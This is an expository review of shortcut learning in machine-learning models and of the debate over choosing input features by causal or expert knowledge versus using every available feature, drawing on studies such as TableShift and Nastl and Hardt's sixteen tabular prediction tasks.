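# Choosing model inputs by prior knowledge as a defence against shortcut learning

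## Shortcut learning, constructs and feature selection

A machine-learning model finds regularities in a collection of examples, the training data, and uses them to make predictions about new cases. Each example has features, which are the input variables (such as a patient's age or the colour of a pixel), and a label, which is the answer the model should reproduce. The label usually stands in for the construct, which is the thing people want the model to predict or measure and is harder to observe. For example, a health survey cannot directly record whether a person has diabetes, the construct, so the label is whether a doctor has diagnosed it. Somebody who never sees a doctor may well have the disease without a diagnosis.

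Shortcut learning happens when a model relies on a cue that accompanies the label in the training data but is not what its developers intended it to use. Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a model can recognise most cows by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. This example comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. That paper covers the neural networks of the 2010s, but the problem persists in larger models. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) cites work from 2024 in which large language models exploited cues peculiar to particular datasets. More broadly, "shortcut" also covers a cue that keeps working but has nothing to do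 with the construct the model is meant to measure.

The narrower sense has a compact formal statement. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, split the input $z$ into a core part and a spurious part and compare two situations, training and deployment. With $y$ for the target and $\perp$ for "is independent of", the two parts must satisfy

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment.}$$

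During training, the spurious part adds information about the target that the core part lacks, but in deployment it adds none. For example, in photographs of cows, the cow's shape is the core part and the grass is the spurious part. When the animal in a training photograph is half hidden or out of focus, the grass makes "cow" more likely than the visible shape alone would. In deployment, where the photographs come from barns, beaches and roads, the background adds no information beyond what the shape provides.

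Under this definition, if the core part determined the label in every case, nothing could add to it, and grass would not count as spurious even if a model used it. Li and colleagues assume a core feature that does determine the label exactly, and define a shortcut by the behaviour of the trained model. They take pairs of inputs that differ in one feature and agree in the other, and measure how much more often the model's answers differ than the true labels do. If that excess is larger for pairs that differ in colour than for pairs that differ in shape, colour is a shortcut relative to shape. This definition is very broad, since they prove that, where a core feature exists, any model with accuracy strictly between zero and one has some shortcut. The definition by Tanaka and colleagues is more useful for choosing inputs, because it describes the data and can be applied before anyone has trained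 a model.

### Chance, change and irrelevance

A correlation can be unsuitable for a model to use for three reasons, which discussions of shortcuts often conflate. It may exist only by chance in one sample, it may be real but change from one setting to another, or it may be real and stable but have no bearing on the construct.

Anyone who searches through enough features in a small dataset will find strong correlations that arise by chance. *Association Is Not Causation*, statistics teaching material from Rafalab, simulates a million pairs of unrelated variables with 25 values each. The highest correlation is 0.82, and a plot of that pair looks convincing. Collecting more data solves this problem, because a fresh sample from the same source will show no such relation.

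A correlation that changes between settings will still appear in a fresh sample from the same source. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. The model had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token that technicians place on the patient, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at that hospital. The relation between hospital and pneumonia was real among the original hospitals but did not hold elsewhere.

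Researchers call each such setting (a hospital, a state, a year) a domain. In-domain accuracy is accuracy on new cases from the training domains, and out-of-domain accuracy is accuracy on cases from other domains. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) defines the shift gap as out-of-domain accuracy minus in-domain accuracy, so a model with 90% accuracy in-domain and 85% out-of-domain has a gap of −5 points. The paper measures the gap for well-tuned standard models on 15 prediction tasks from health, finance, education and public policy. The gap ranged from −1.25 points, for predicting income in a different region, to −34.49 points, for predicting whether a pupil at a different school will answer the next question correctly. The benchmark includes only tasks with a significant gap, so its results can't be used to estimate how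 common such losses are.

A gap between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy does not prove that a model used a shortcut. The mix of inputs, the frequency of each label, and the way the target depends on the inputs can all change between domains. Only the last change, called concept shift, means that a relation the model learned no longer holds. In the TableShift experiments, in-domain accuracy and the change in label frequencies together accounted for 99% of the variation in out-of-domain accuracy. A large gap may therefore mainly reflect a much higher or lower proportion of sick patients in the new domain.

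The remaining fault is relying on a correlation that holds everywhere but is still wrong to use. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of systems that detect abusive comments online. Minority groups are frequent targets of abuse, so comments that mention them are more often abusive than other comments, and there is no reason to expect this to change soon. But a model that uses this correlation will flag innocent comments that contain the word "gay" or "lesbian". The construct is abuse, and mentioning a group is not part of it. The formal definition by Tanaka and colleagues does not cover this case, because the mention of a group still adds information in deployment.

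A correlation's origin does not determine which of these faults it has. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, distinguish correlations that exist in the world from those created by data collection. Waterbirds spend more time near water than landbirds do, whereas a photographer's signature on every waterbird picture in a dataset would be an accident of collection. Better sampling would remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with water, and a model that identifies birds by the water behind them would still fail on a duck in a car park.

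### Four senses of "spurious"

The usual word for all of these cues is "spurious", and it does not help to keep them apart. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) treats "spurious" and "shortcut" as near synonyms, with the difference that "spurious" more often refers to accidents of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" to features that a model picks up easily. Statisticians use the word for a correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang read 65 machine-learning papers closely and found that researchers in practice mean one of four other things:

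- Relevance: the correlation has nothing to do with the task.
- Generalizability: it does not hold in data the model has not met.
- Human-likeness: a person doing the same task would not use it.
- Harmfulness: using it does social or ethical damage.

The pneumonia model fails in all four senses, which makes it a popular example but a poor guide to cases where a correlation is spurious in some senses and not others. Bell and Wang note that the height of the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so a statistician would call their correlation spurious, but it is stable and useful for predicting tides.

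The two problems also need different remedies. When a correlation changes between domains, the problem is generalizability, and the natural response is to collect data from more domains, check which relations hold in all of them, and drop or down-weight the rest. For the abuse detector, this would not help and could do harm. Data from more domains would only confirm that comments mentioning minority groups are more often abusive, so a method that looks for stable relations would keep the feature. The objection to the feature is that it is irrelevant or harmful, and more data cannot resolve this because it requires a decision about what the model may use.

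No correlation holds under every conceivable change of conditions, so a demand for generalizability means little until someone specifies which conditions matter. Relevance also depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues note that if the aim were to classify birds by habitat, the water in the background would be relevant and the bird's own markings would be spurious. Choosing inputs by prior knowledge is primarily a judgement of relevance. Whether it also helps with correlations that change between domains depends on whether the relevant features are the stable ones, which is an empirical question.

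### Selection by data and the held-out sample

Most feature selection in machine learning is data-driven and involves no such judgement. A feature is included because it predicts the label in the training data or adds something the other features lack. *Algorithm, expert, or both?* (Kornowicz and Thommes, 2025) sorts the methods into three families. Filter methods score features from the data alone, for instance by how strongly each one correlates with the label, without training the final model. Wrapper methods train a model on different subsets of features and keep the subset that predicts best. Embedded methods select features during training. The standard example is LASSO regression, which penalises large coefficients so that many shrink to exactly zero, and keeps only the features with non-zero coefficients.

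All of these methods favour grass as a feature because it predicts cows. The usual safeguard against a bad choice is to set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on the part set aside. This works well against chance correlations, provided nobody used the held-out cases when choosing the features. It does nothing against shortcuts, because a random split gives both parts the same make-up. If nine in ten cows in the training part stand on grass, about nine in ten in the held-out part do too, so a model that detects grass scores equally well on both.

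Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcut learning with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules separate them, based on shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) or position. All three can succeed on a random held-out sample, so high accuracy there doesn't show which one a model has learned. Their small network had learned position, and it did no better than guessing when they moved the shapes to other corners.

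Tanaka and colleagues measured the same effect in a case where the correct answer is known. Their models predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better at finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they encounter, not the size of the differences between them. Stretching the scale of the values while keeping their order therefore changes neither the algorithms' behaviour nor the correct prediction. A model with 59 features describing the function reached an $R^2$ of 0.85 on held-out cases (1 is perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average), but fell to 0.23 after the stretching. A model restricted to the 36 features that stretching cannot alter scored 0.45 both times. Anyone relying on the held-out cases alone would have picked the first model, which relied on features that stretching alters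 even though its inputs included all 36 that it does not.

The paper presents the result as proof that this can happen, shown for one pair of algorithms on one set of test functions. The comparison between the two models became inconclusive when the analysis also allowed for chance in the choice of functions. The large fall in the first model's score is harder to dismiss, because nothing that matters to the algorithms had changed.

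Testing in a new domain is better than testing on a random sample, but it exposes a shortcut only if the new domain breaks the correlation that the shortcut relies on. A test set of stars and moons in random sizes would catch a model that counts pixels but not one that relies on position. No test of accuracy can detect reliance on a correlation that is stable but irrelevant, because that reliance does not reduce accuracy.

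### What counts as a prior link

The alternative is concept-based selection, in which people choose a feature because they had reason, before looking at the data, to connect it with the construct. They may consult specialists or the research literature. They accept at least five different kinds of connection.

A feature may be part of the construct's definition. Singla and Feizi used this criterion for images in *Salient ImageNet* (2021). They treated limbs as a core attribute of the class "dog" because having limbs is part of what a dog is, and anything outside the definition as spurious. The criterion suits visible objects but is less suited to prediction, because someone who already has the measurements that define a disease has little need for a model to predict it.

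A feature may also be a cause of the target. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) classified the variables in 16 prediction tasks using published research, official sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They counted a feature as causal only if it almost certainly influences the target and influence in the other direction is hard to argue. For diabetes, this left education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Their wider "arguably causal" group adds features whose influence is plausible but uncertain or could run both ways. Obesity, for example, raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment for diabetes can also cause weight gain. Causes are central to the debate because a theorem shows that they are the safest predictors under certain conditions. Those conditions do not always hold. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain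 Generalization* (2025) notes that several of the causal features in Nastl and Hardt's study show concept shift, while some features that are not causes stay stable.

A third possibility is that a feature is an effect of the target. Diabetes can lead to high blood pressure, coronary heart disease and stroke, and Nastl and Hardt call such features anti-causal. A doctor would think it odd to ignore them, since diagnosis is largely reasoning from effects to causes.

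Sometimes people know exactly what information an outcome depends on. For example, the rules of the optimisation algorithms use the order of values but not their size. Such knowledge is the strongest reason to include or exclude a feature, but it is rarely available outside engineered systems. Even there, it has to fit the specific system. A different pair of algorithms does use the size of the values, so features computed from order alone left out information needed for the prediction.

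The weakest kind of link between an input and the outcome is a shared subject. Flu vaccination and diabetes both concern health, so a panel asked whether a question about flu vaccination is "relevant" to diabetes might accept it for that reason, without being able to say what connects the two.

These rules can select different features from the same data. High blood pressure is an acceptable predictor of diabetes under a rule that allows effects or any feature related to the subject, but not under one that allows only causes. In Nastl and Hardt's diabetes task, 4 of the 25 features qualify as causal and 17 as at least arguably causal. For deaths in intensive care, the figures are 5 and 1,445 out of 7,491. A study that admits only features that are clearly causes and a study that admits whatever an expert considers relevant both test prior knowledge, but they test different rules, so a poor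 result for the five-feature model is little evidence of how a model with 1,445 features would perform.

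## The case for choosing inputs by prior knowledge

Supporters of concept-based selection make four arguments. Training data may contain nothing that separates a shortcut from the construct. When the data do contain such evidence, neural networks often use it poorly. Searching through many features also turns up chance correlations. Finally, under certain conditions, the causes of a target are the safest features to rely on when other things change.

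### Cues that always coincide with the construct

Suppose that every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and no other animal does. A rule that detects cows and a rule that detects grass then give the same answer for every photograph, and a million more photographs of the same kind would not separate them. In symbols, if $z_{\text{spurious}} = z_{\text{core}}$ in every training case, then $f(z_{\text{spurious}}) = f(z_{\text{core}})$ for any function $f$, so the two rules fit the data equally well by any measure. Choosing between them requires something from outside these data, such as a person's knowledge, data from another setting, or a built-in tendency of the learning method.

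A network's built-in tendency can favour the wrong cue. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes an experiment with collages that join a handwritten digit to a small photograph of an object. Both halves predict the label in training. Each of two test sets keeps a different half informative and randomises the other, which shows which half a network relies on. A network with a standard activation function (the nonlinear step inside each unit) relied mostly on the digits, which are simpler. The researchers could shift its reliance towards either half by changing only the activation function. However, someone choosing between these functions must already know which half matters, because the training set is equally consistent with both.

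*A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* (Bellamy, Hernán and Beam, 2022) concludes that developers should use expert knowledge to identify shortcuts and remove them before training. They argue that only causal knowledge can distinguish a shortcut from other predictive features. This is right when the shortcut and the label coincide in every example, but too strong otherwise. A single photograph of a cow on a beach counts against a rule that identifies cows by grass. Data from several hospitals can also expose a cue that identifies the hospital, because such a cue predicts disease in the pooled data but not within any one hospital.

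### Features that are easy to extract

Exceptions to a shortcut help only if the learning method gives them enough weight. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* tested whether neural networks do so. Each artificial case had a core feature and a shortcut feature, and the researchers controlled the predictivity and availability of each. Predictivity, the share of cases in which the feature alone gives the correct label, was 0.9 for the core feature and 0.9 or less for the shortcut. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input. The researchers raised it mainly by multiplying the shortcut's contribution to the input, in some runs by a factor 64 times the core feature's.

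After training on 3,200 cases, each network classified 900 test cases that covered the combinations of the two features evenly. The researchers measured how closely its answers followed the shortcut rather than the core feature. They then subtracted the same measure for a statistically optimal classifier, because the two features were correlated and even an optimal classifier may make some use of the shortcut. The resulting shortcut bias runs from −1 to 1, and one network scored 0.53. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied on it more even though it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a larger bias, while linear models had little.

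A theoretical analysis in the same paper gives a simple rule for an idealised network with one nonlinear layer. If $a$ is a feature's availability and $\rho$ its predictivity, the network is more sensitive to the shortcut when

$$a_{\text{shortcut}}\,\mu_{\text{shortcut}} > a_{\text{core}}\,\mu_{\text{core}}, \qquad \mu = \Phi^{-1}(\rho),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A predictivity of 0.9 gives $\mu = 1.28$ and a predictivity of 0.7 gives 0.52. A shortcut that is right 70% of the time would therefore outweigh a core feature that is right 90% of the time once it was about 2.4 times as available. The derivation uses several approximations and establishes the direction of the bias, not its size.

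The researchers found the same pattern in images. They trained networks to classify birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where the bird indicated the correct label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy fell on test images where bird and background indicated different labels, much more than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, deleting parts of the background or removing the background's colour each made the networks rely more on the bird. Pretraining on a large general image collection reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

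Later work supports the finding and adds conditions. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) also finds that shortcuts in real data are less predictive but more available than core features. In Li and colleagues' images of digits, colour matched the label 90% of the time and accounted for about 25% of the raw images' variance. Networks picked up such high-variance features early in training.

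More data can sometimes overcome the bias. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) built features from strings of bits, where the correct label depends on whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings are harder to learn. With two competing features and at least 80,000 training cases, a simple multilayer network and a Transformer, the architecture behind large language models, both learned to use the better feature. In a harder test, five easy features were each right 60% of the time and one difficult feature was always right. With 8,000 cases, both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but mostly failed to use the difficult feature once its string reached ten bits. An unlimited supply of new cases improved the multilayer network's accuracy, but the Transformer often did worse.

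These experiments show why leaving a known shortcut in the data can do harm even when a better feature is present. The argument is strongest for deep networks that process images and text. It is weaker for tables of patient records, because developers can put all columns on the same scale, which removes one source of unequal availability, and they often use linear models. In a nonlinear network, though, several columns that record nearly the same thing would still give that information extra weight.

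### Chance correlations among many candidates

Consider a dataset with 100 cases and 1,000 features, none of which has any relation to the target. Some will still correlate with it. To find how many exceed 0.2 in either direction, convert that correlation $r$ into a $t$ statistic for $n$ cases:

$$t = \frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} = \frac{0.2 \times \sqrt{98}}{\sqrt{0.96}} \approx 2.02.$$

For roughly normal data, an unrelated feature has a probability of about 0.046 of producing a value at least this far from zero. Among 1,000 unrelated features, the expected number that do so is therefore $1{,}000 \times 0.046 = 46$. If people had cut the list to 20 candidates before looking at the data, the expected number would be $20 \times 0.046 \approx 0.9$, even if all 20 were irrelevant.

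With 400 cases, the expected number among the original 1,000 features falls to about 0.06, but more data does not remove a systematic shortcut. In Bellamy and colleagues' example of chest X-rays, a model given enough images will learn to ignore the number of ribs, which has no connection with COVID-19, but will keep using a hospital's watermark.

Any shortlist of features fixed in advance, even a random one, reduces the number of chance correlations. Prior knowledge is better than random choice because it makes the shortlist more likely to contain features that really do predict the target. The advantage is greatest when there are few cases and many candidate features, as in studies of gene activity. In *Ten quick tips for ensuring machine learning model validity*, Goh, Kabir and colleagues (2024) advise developers to use established knowledge when they select features. They cite a comparison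 in which published sets of genes predicted breast cancer outcomes no better than random sets of the same size. Good predictions were therefore weak evidence for the particular genes that researchers had selected. The result does not prove that the published sets arose by chance, since random sets could also predict well if many genes reflect the same underlying process.

### Causes and the worst case

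The causal argument starts from the idea that a cause often produces its effect in the same way even when the cause becomes more or less common. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from hiring. A degree from a prestigious university may predict success because many successful employees have one, but a candidate's skills may be the actual cause of good performance. A model that relies on the degree can then fail when good candidates come from elsewhere.

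*Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling* (Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues, 2020) compares two predictors of Alzheimer's disease. One is APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of the disease. If the variant is more common in a new population but affects the brain in the same way, the risks for carriers and non-carriers stay the same, so a model fitted to the original population still works. The other predictor is a high level of tau protein in the fluid around the brain and spine, which is an effect of the disease. Suppose that 80% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it have high tau. Where 10% of people have the disease, a person with high tau has it with probability $0.08/(0.08+0.09) = 47\%$. Where 40% have it, the probability is $0.32/(0.32+0.06) = 84\%$. A model fitted to the first population would therefore badly underestimate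 the risk in the second, even though the disease affects tau in the same way in both.

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, turn this idea into a theorem. Let $S$ be a set of features for which the distribution of the target $Y$ given $X_S$ is the same in every domain. The theorem concerns the predictor that uses only these features and outputs the average value of $Y$ for each combination of their values, $f^*(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S = x_S]$. Among all predictors, including those that use every feature, this one minimises the worst-case squared error:

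$$f^* \in \arg\min_f \; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_P\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ contains all domains in which the distribution of $Y$ given $X_S$ is unchanged, however much everything else differs. For any such domain, there is another with the same joint distribution of $X_S$ and $Y$ in which the remaining features are noise. The error of $f^*$ is the same in both. In the second domain, no predictor has lower error than $f^*$, because only $X_S$ carries information about $Y$. Every other predictor therefore has a worst-case error at least as high as that of $f^*$.

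A small example shows how an input that improves predictions at one hospital can worsen them at another. Let the severity of a disease be $Y = X + \varepsilon$, where $X$ is its cause, and let a laboratory test give $Z = Y + \eta$. The cause and both noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Predicting severity from the cause alone gives a mean squared error of 1. The best predictor that uses both, $0.5X + 0.5Z$, reduces the error to 0.5. If a new hospital reports the test on a reversed scale, so that $Z = -Y + \eta$, the error of that predictor rises to 3.5, while the model that uses only the cause still has an error of 1.

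The theorem itself says nothing about causes. The direct causes of the target form a suitable set $S$ if three conditions hold:

- The features include every direct cause. An unrecorded cause does no harm only if it is unrelated to the recorded ones and has the same distribution in every domain.
- No hidden confounder influences both the target and one of these features.
- The mechanism that produces the target from its causes is the same in every domain, including those where people will use the model.

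Developers can check whether a relation is the same across their training domains, but they have to assume that it stays the same in a domain from which they have no data. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call this a strong assumption and doubt that any useful guarantee about new domains is possible without one like it. Nastl and Hardt used their 16 prediction tasks to test whether real datasets come close enough to these conditions.

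*Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) also notes that a predictor with a worst-case guarantee may not be the best choice in a particular new domain. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues give an example in which leaving out an effect of the target lowers the average error as well, but only if the effect's relation to the target averages zero across domains or varies enough between them. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) describes cases in which a model that keeps the unstable features and corrects for their changes has a larger worst-case error when it uses all the stable features than when it uses none of them.

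### Choosing features from a causal diagram

In a causal diagram, variables are points and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. Bellamy and colleagues use one to analyse a model that detects COVID-19 from chest X-rays taken at four hospitals. Infection makes the lungs look more opaque, so an arrow runs from COVID-19 to lung opacity. Infection also affects where a patient goes for treatment, and each hospital prints its own watermark on its images, so a second path runs from COVID-19 through the hospital to the watermark. No path runs from COVID-19 to the number of ribs. A model trained on these images can use both opacity and the watermark. At a fifth hospital that prints no watermark, only the path to opacity remains.

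They define a shortcut feature as one connected to the target by at least one path that differs between training and deployment. Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on where people intend to use the model. The watermark would remain informative if the model stayed in the original four hospitals and patients kept going to them in the same way. They propose cropping the watermarks out of the images before training, but acknowledge that such removal is not always possible, since scanners from different manufacturers leave invisible traces that a model can still exploit.

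Lung opacity is an effect of COVID-19, so a rule that allows only causes would exclude the sign that doctors look for. Bellamy and colleagues include it because they expect the disease to affect the lungs in the same way everywhere. Their rule is therefore much more permissive than one that allows only direct causes, but it relies more on judgements about which relations will last.

Another way to select features from a diagram is to use the target's Markov blanket. This is the smallest set $M$ of features that makes every other feature $V$ redundant:

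$$\Pr(Y \mid M, V) = \Pr(Y \mid M).$$

Under standard conditions that link the diagram to the data, the blanket consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. This last group helps because it offers rival explanations for the effects. If a patient has a cough, for example, knowing that they smoke makes an infection less likely. Moraffah and colleagues illustrate the blanket with a diagram of 11 features. Five belong to it, four are connected to the target but redundant once the five are known, and two are unconnected to the target.

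Piccininni and colleagues tested this method in 100,000 simulated datasets, each with 10,000 cases and 25 variables linked by a random causal diagram. One variable was a yes-or-no outcome, and eight types of model predicted its probability from the others. The researchers measured calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk. The table gives the results for the 62,159 datasets in which they could calculate this error for every model.

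| Model and features supplied | Mean number of features | Mean calibration error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression, Markov blanket | 4.1 | 0.0196 |
| Logistic regression, all features connected to the outcome | 20.8 | 0.0197 |
| Logistic regression, all features | 24 | 0.0198 |
| Elastic net, all features | 24 | 0.0199 |
| LASSO, all features | 24 | 0.0200 |
| Logistic regression, direct causes only | 1.9 | 0.0221 |
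| Ridge regression, all features | 24 | 0.0389 |
| Random forest, all features | 24 | 0.0405 |

The Markov blanket gave the lowest average error, but its advantage over ordinary logistic regression with all 24 features was only about 0.02 percentage points, and it was at least as good in only 57% of the datasets. Its clearer benefit is that it needed about four features instead of 24, which makes a model easier to understand and means it takes fewer resources to use.

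The test conditions also favoured the method. The Markov blanket came from the true diagram, which nobody has in practice, and the simulated relations had the simple form that logistic regression assumes. The researchers say such ideal conditions are unlikely in real settings. The test cases came from the same simulated population as the training cases, so the experiment does not show whether the blanket protects against shortcuts or changes between domains.

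The model with only direct causes had a larger error than the one with all features, which is consistent with the worst-case theorem. Using only direct causes protects a model when other relations change, but nothing changed in these simulations, so leaving out the effects only discarded useful information. The Markov blanket includes effects and is the better choice when conditions stay the same. A compromise is to keep the direct causes and add any effects whose relation to the target is also stable. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, the smallest set that predicts best while remaining stable lies within the Markov blanket and contains all the direct causes.

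Few developers of medical models use methods of this kind. Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, searched the literature up to September 2023 for ways of building clinical models that carry over to new populations. They included 18 papers, 13 from the 1,761 articles their database searches returned and five from other sources. Some of these papers propose data-driven methods and others rely on causal knowledge. The reviewers suggest that uptake is low partly because developers do not know about these methods, and they call for comparisons between them on simulated and real data.

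## The case for using every available feature

The worst-case theorem protects a model against relations that may change without limit. Supporters of using every feature reply that real domains seldom differ that much, and that the theorem's conditions rarely hold in ordinary data. Surveys and hospital databases omit many causes, and even a causal relation can vary from place to place. Nastl and Hardt note that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. If causes are no more stable than other features, excluding the others loses information and may bring no benefit.

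### Sixteen tasks with natural changes of domain

Nastl and Hardt tested this in 2024 with data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen of their tasks come from the TableShift benchmark and two from earlier work. For each task, they trained models on some domains and tested them on others. The table shows seven of the tasks, with the number of features in each set.

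| Task | Training domains | Test domain | All | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Income | Eight US regions | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Diabetes | White respondents | Other racial groups | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Voting | Three US regions | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Unemployment | People with a high school diploma | People without one | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Death in intensive care | Other or no insurance | Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
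| Sepsis | Up to 47 hours in intensive care | Longer stays | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| Correct answer by a pupil | About 700 schools | 10 other schools | 15 | 13 | 9 |

In the diabetes task, whether a feature was classed as causal or only arguably causal often depended on whether a diagnosis could change it. Having smoked at least 100 cigarettes in one's life counts as causal, since a later diagnosis cannot change it. Smoking now is only arguably causal, because a diagnosis gives people a reason to quit. Diet, exercise, drinking and income are also arguably causal, for similar reasons. Marital status counts as causal because research links marital stress to diabetes.

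The six anti-causal features include complications such as stroke, as well as health insurance, because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get cover. Only two features, the state where a person lives and the year of the survey, belong to none of these groups.

In every task, the researchers trained 12 types of model, including boosted decision trees and neural networks. Eight tasks had enough training domains for another 11 types, most of which are designed to find patterns that the domains share. The researchers trained 42,000 models in total, using 50 settings for each type and three feature sets. They tuned the models on held-out cases from the training domains, so the test domain had no influence on the settings. They then compared the best combinations of in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy that each feature set achieved.

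### Higher accuracy and smaller losses

In all 16 tasks, models with all features had the highest accuracy, within the error bars, both in-domain and out-of-domain. Models with the arguably causal features did at least as well as those with only the strictly causal ones in every task. In seven tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common label for everyone.

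The qualification about error bars matters because some of these wins are close to ties. In the diabetes task, a model that always predicts "no diabetes" is right for roughly 87% of the White respondents and 83% of the others, and every feature set came within about a percentage point of those figures. In the income task, by contrast, using all features raised out-of-domain accuracy by about 20 points over always predicting the same label.

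The shift gap, which is the loss of accuracy in the new domain, was also significantly smaller with all features in seven tasks. It was smaller with causal features only in predicting deaths in intensive care, because there the model predicted survival, the more common outcome, for every patient. Changes in the inputs cannot affect a model that ignores them, so a small gap means little unless accuracy is also good.

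More surprisingly, adding anti-causal features to the causal features improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five tasks that included them. On their own, the anti-causal features did no better in-domain than a constant prediction, and in two tasks they did extremely badly out-of-domain, as one would expect from the causal argument.

None of the five methods that search automatically for causal structure did better than standard models using the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks where the researchers could run them. One of the five, invariant risk minimisation, looks for a representation of the features in which the same classifier is best in every training domain.

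Algorithms that infer causes from patterns of statistical independence usually found none. For diabetes, two of them returned high blood pressure as the only cause, although Nastl and Hardt classify it as an effect.

### Features that stand in for missing causes

Some features helped out-of-domain prediction even though Nastl and Hardt saw no direct causal link to the target. In a separate test, the researchers removed anti-causal and unrelated features one at a time and measured the change in accuracy. Removing a person's relationship to the head of the household significantly reduced accuracy in predicting income and food stamp receipt. Opinions on abortion, religion and gun control helped to predict whether somebody votes, and the state where a person lives helped to predict high blood pressure.

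They suggest that these features carry information about circumstances that the data do not record directly. Opinions may indicate membership of a social group that regards voting as a duty, and such groups may exist in the South as well as elsewhere. A person's state can reflect economic conditions that affect health. When the data omit some direct causes, a feature with no influence of its own can partly replace them, but a rule that admits only causes would exclude it.

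Knowing the hospital helped to predict sepsis out-of-domain, probably because hospitals treat patients with different levels of risk. This contrasts with the pneumonia model that relied on hospital markers. In the sepsis task, the new domain consisted of longer stays at the same hospitals, so what the model had learned about each hospital remained useful. The feature would be much less reliable in a hospital that contributed no training data.

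### Domains that differ only in their mix of cases

Nastl and Hardt offer a partial explanation for the success of the full feature set. Suppose that two domains contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions. Each domain is then a positive reweighting of the other. If the weights $w$ depend only on the features $x$, the probability of each label $y$ for given features does not change:

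$$P_{\text{new}}(x,y)=w(x)\,P_{\text{train}}(x,y),\quad w(x)>0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad P_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=P_{\text{train}}(y\mid x).$$

The most accurate answer for each combination of features is therefore the same in both domains, so a classifier that makes the best use of all features in the first domain also does so in the second.

An invented example shows why this can fail for a smaller set of features. Suppose obesity can cause diabetes, and diabetes can cause high blood pressure. A clinic uses a model trained on a general survey. The clinic recruits people through blood-pressure checks, so high blood pressure is more common among its patients than in the survey. Within each of the four groups below, the risk of diabetes is the same in the clinic and the survey.

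| Group | Share of survey | Share of clinic | Risk of diabetes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither condition | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| High blood pressure only | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| Obesity only | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Both conditions | 20% | 35% | 60% |

A model with both features should predict diabetes only for people with both conditions, the only group whose risk is above 50%. This rule is correct for 80% of people in the survey and 75% of the clinic's patients, and no other rule based on these features would be more accurate in either group.

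If the model uses obesity alone, its most accurate option is to predict "no diabetes" for everyone, because obese people in the survey have an average risk of 45% (half have a risk of 30% and half a risk of 60%). This model is right for 76% of the survey but only 68% of the clinic's patients. Its shift gap is −8 points, compared with −5 for the model with both features. Obese people at the clinic have a higher average risk, 53%, because more of them also have high blood pressure. The relation between diabetes and its cause, obesity, therefore differs between the survey and the clinic, even though the relation between diabetes and the two features together is the same.

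High blood pressure alone is equally useless in this example. People who have it face an average diabetes risk of 40% in the survey, so a model with only this feature also predicts "no diabetes" for everyone. The two features improve on a constant prediction only when combined. This may partly explain why anti-causal features did so little alone in the 16 tasks but still helped when the researchers added them to causal ones.

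The argument is compatible with the worst-case theorem, which supports using any set of features whose relation to the target stays the same, including the full set if it meets that condition. The two sides therefore disagree about which relations are stable in practice, not about the mathematics.

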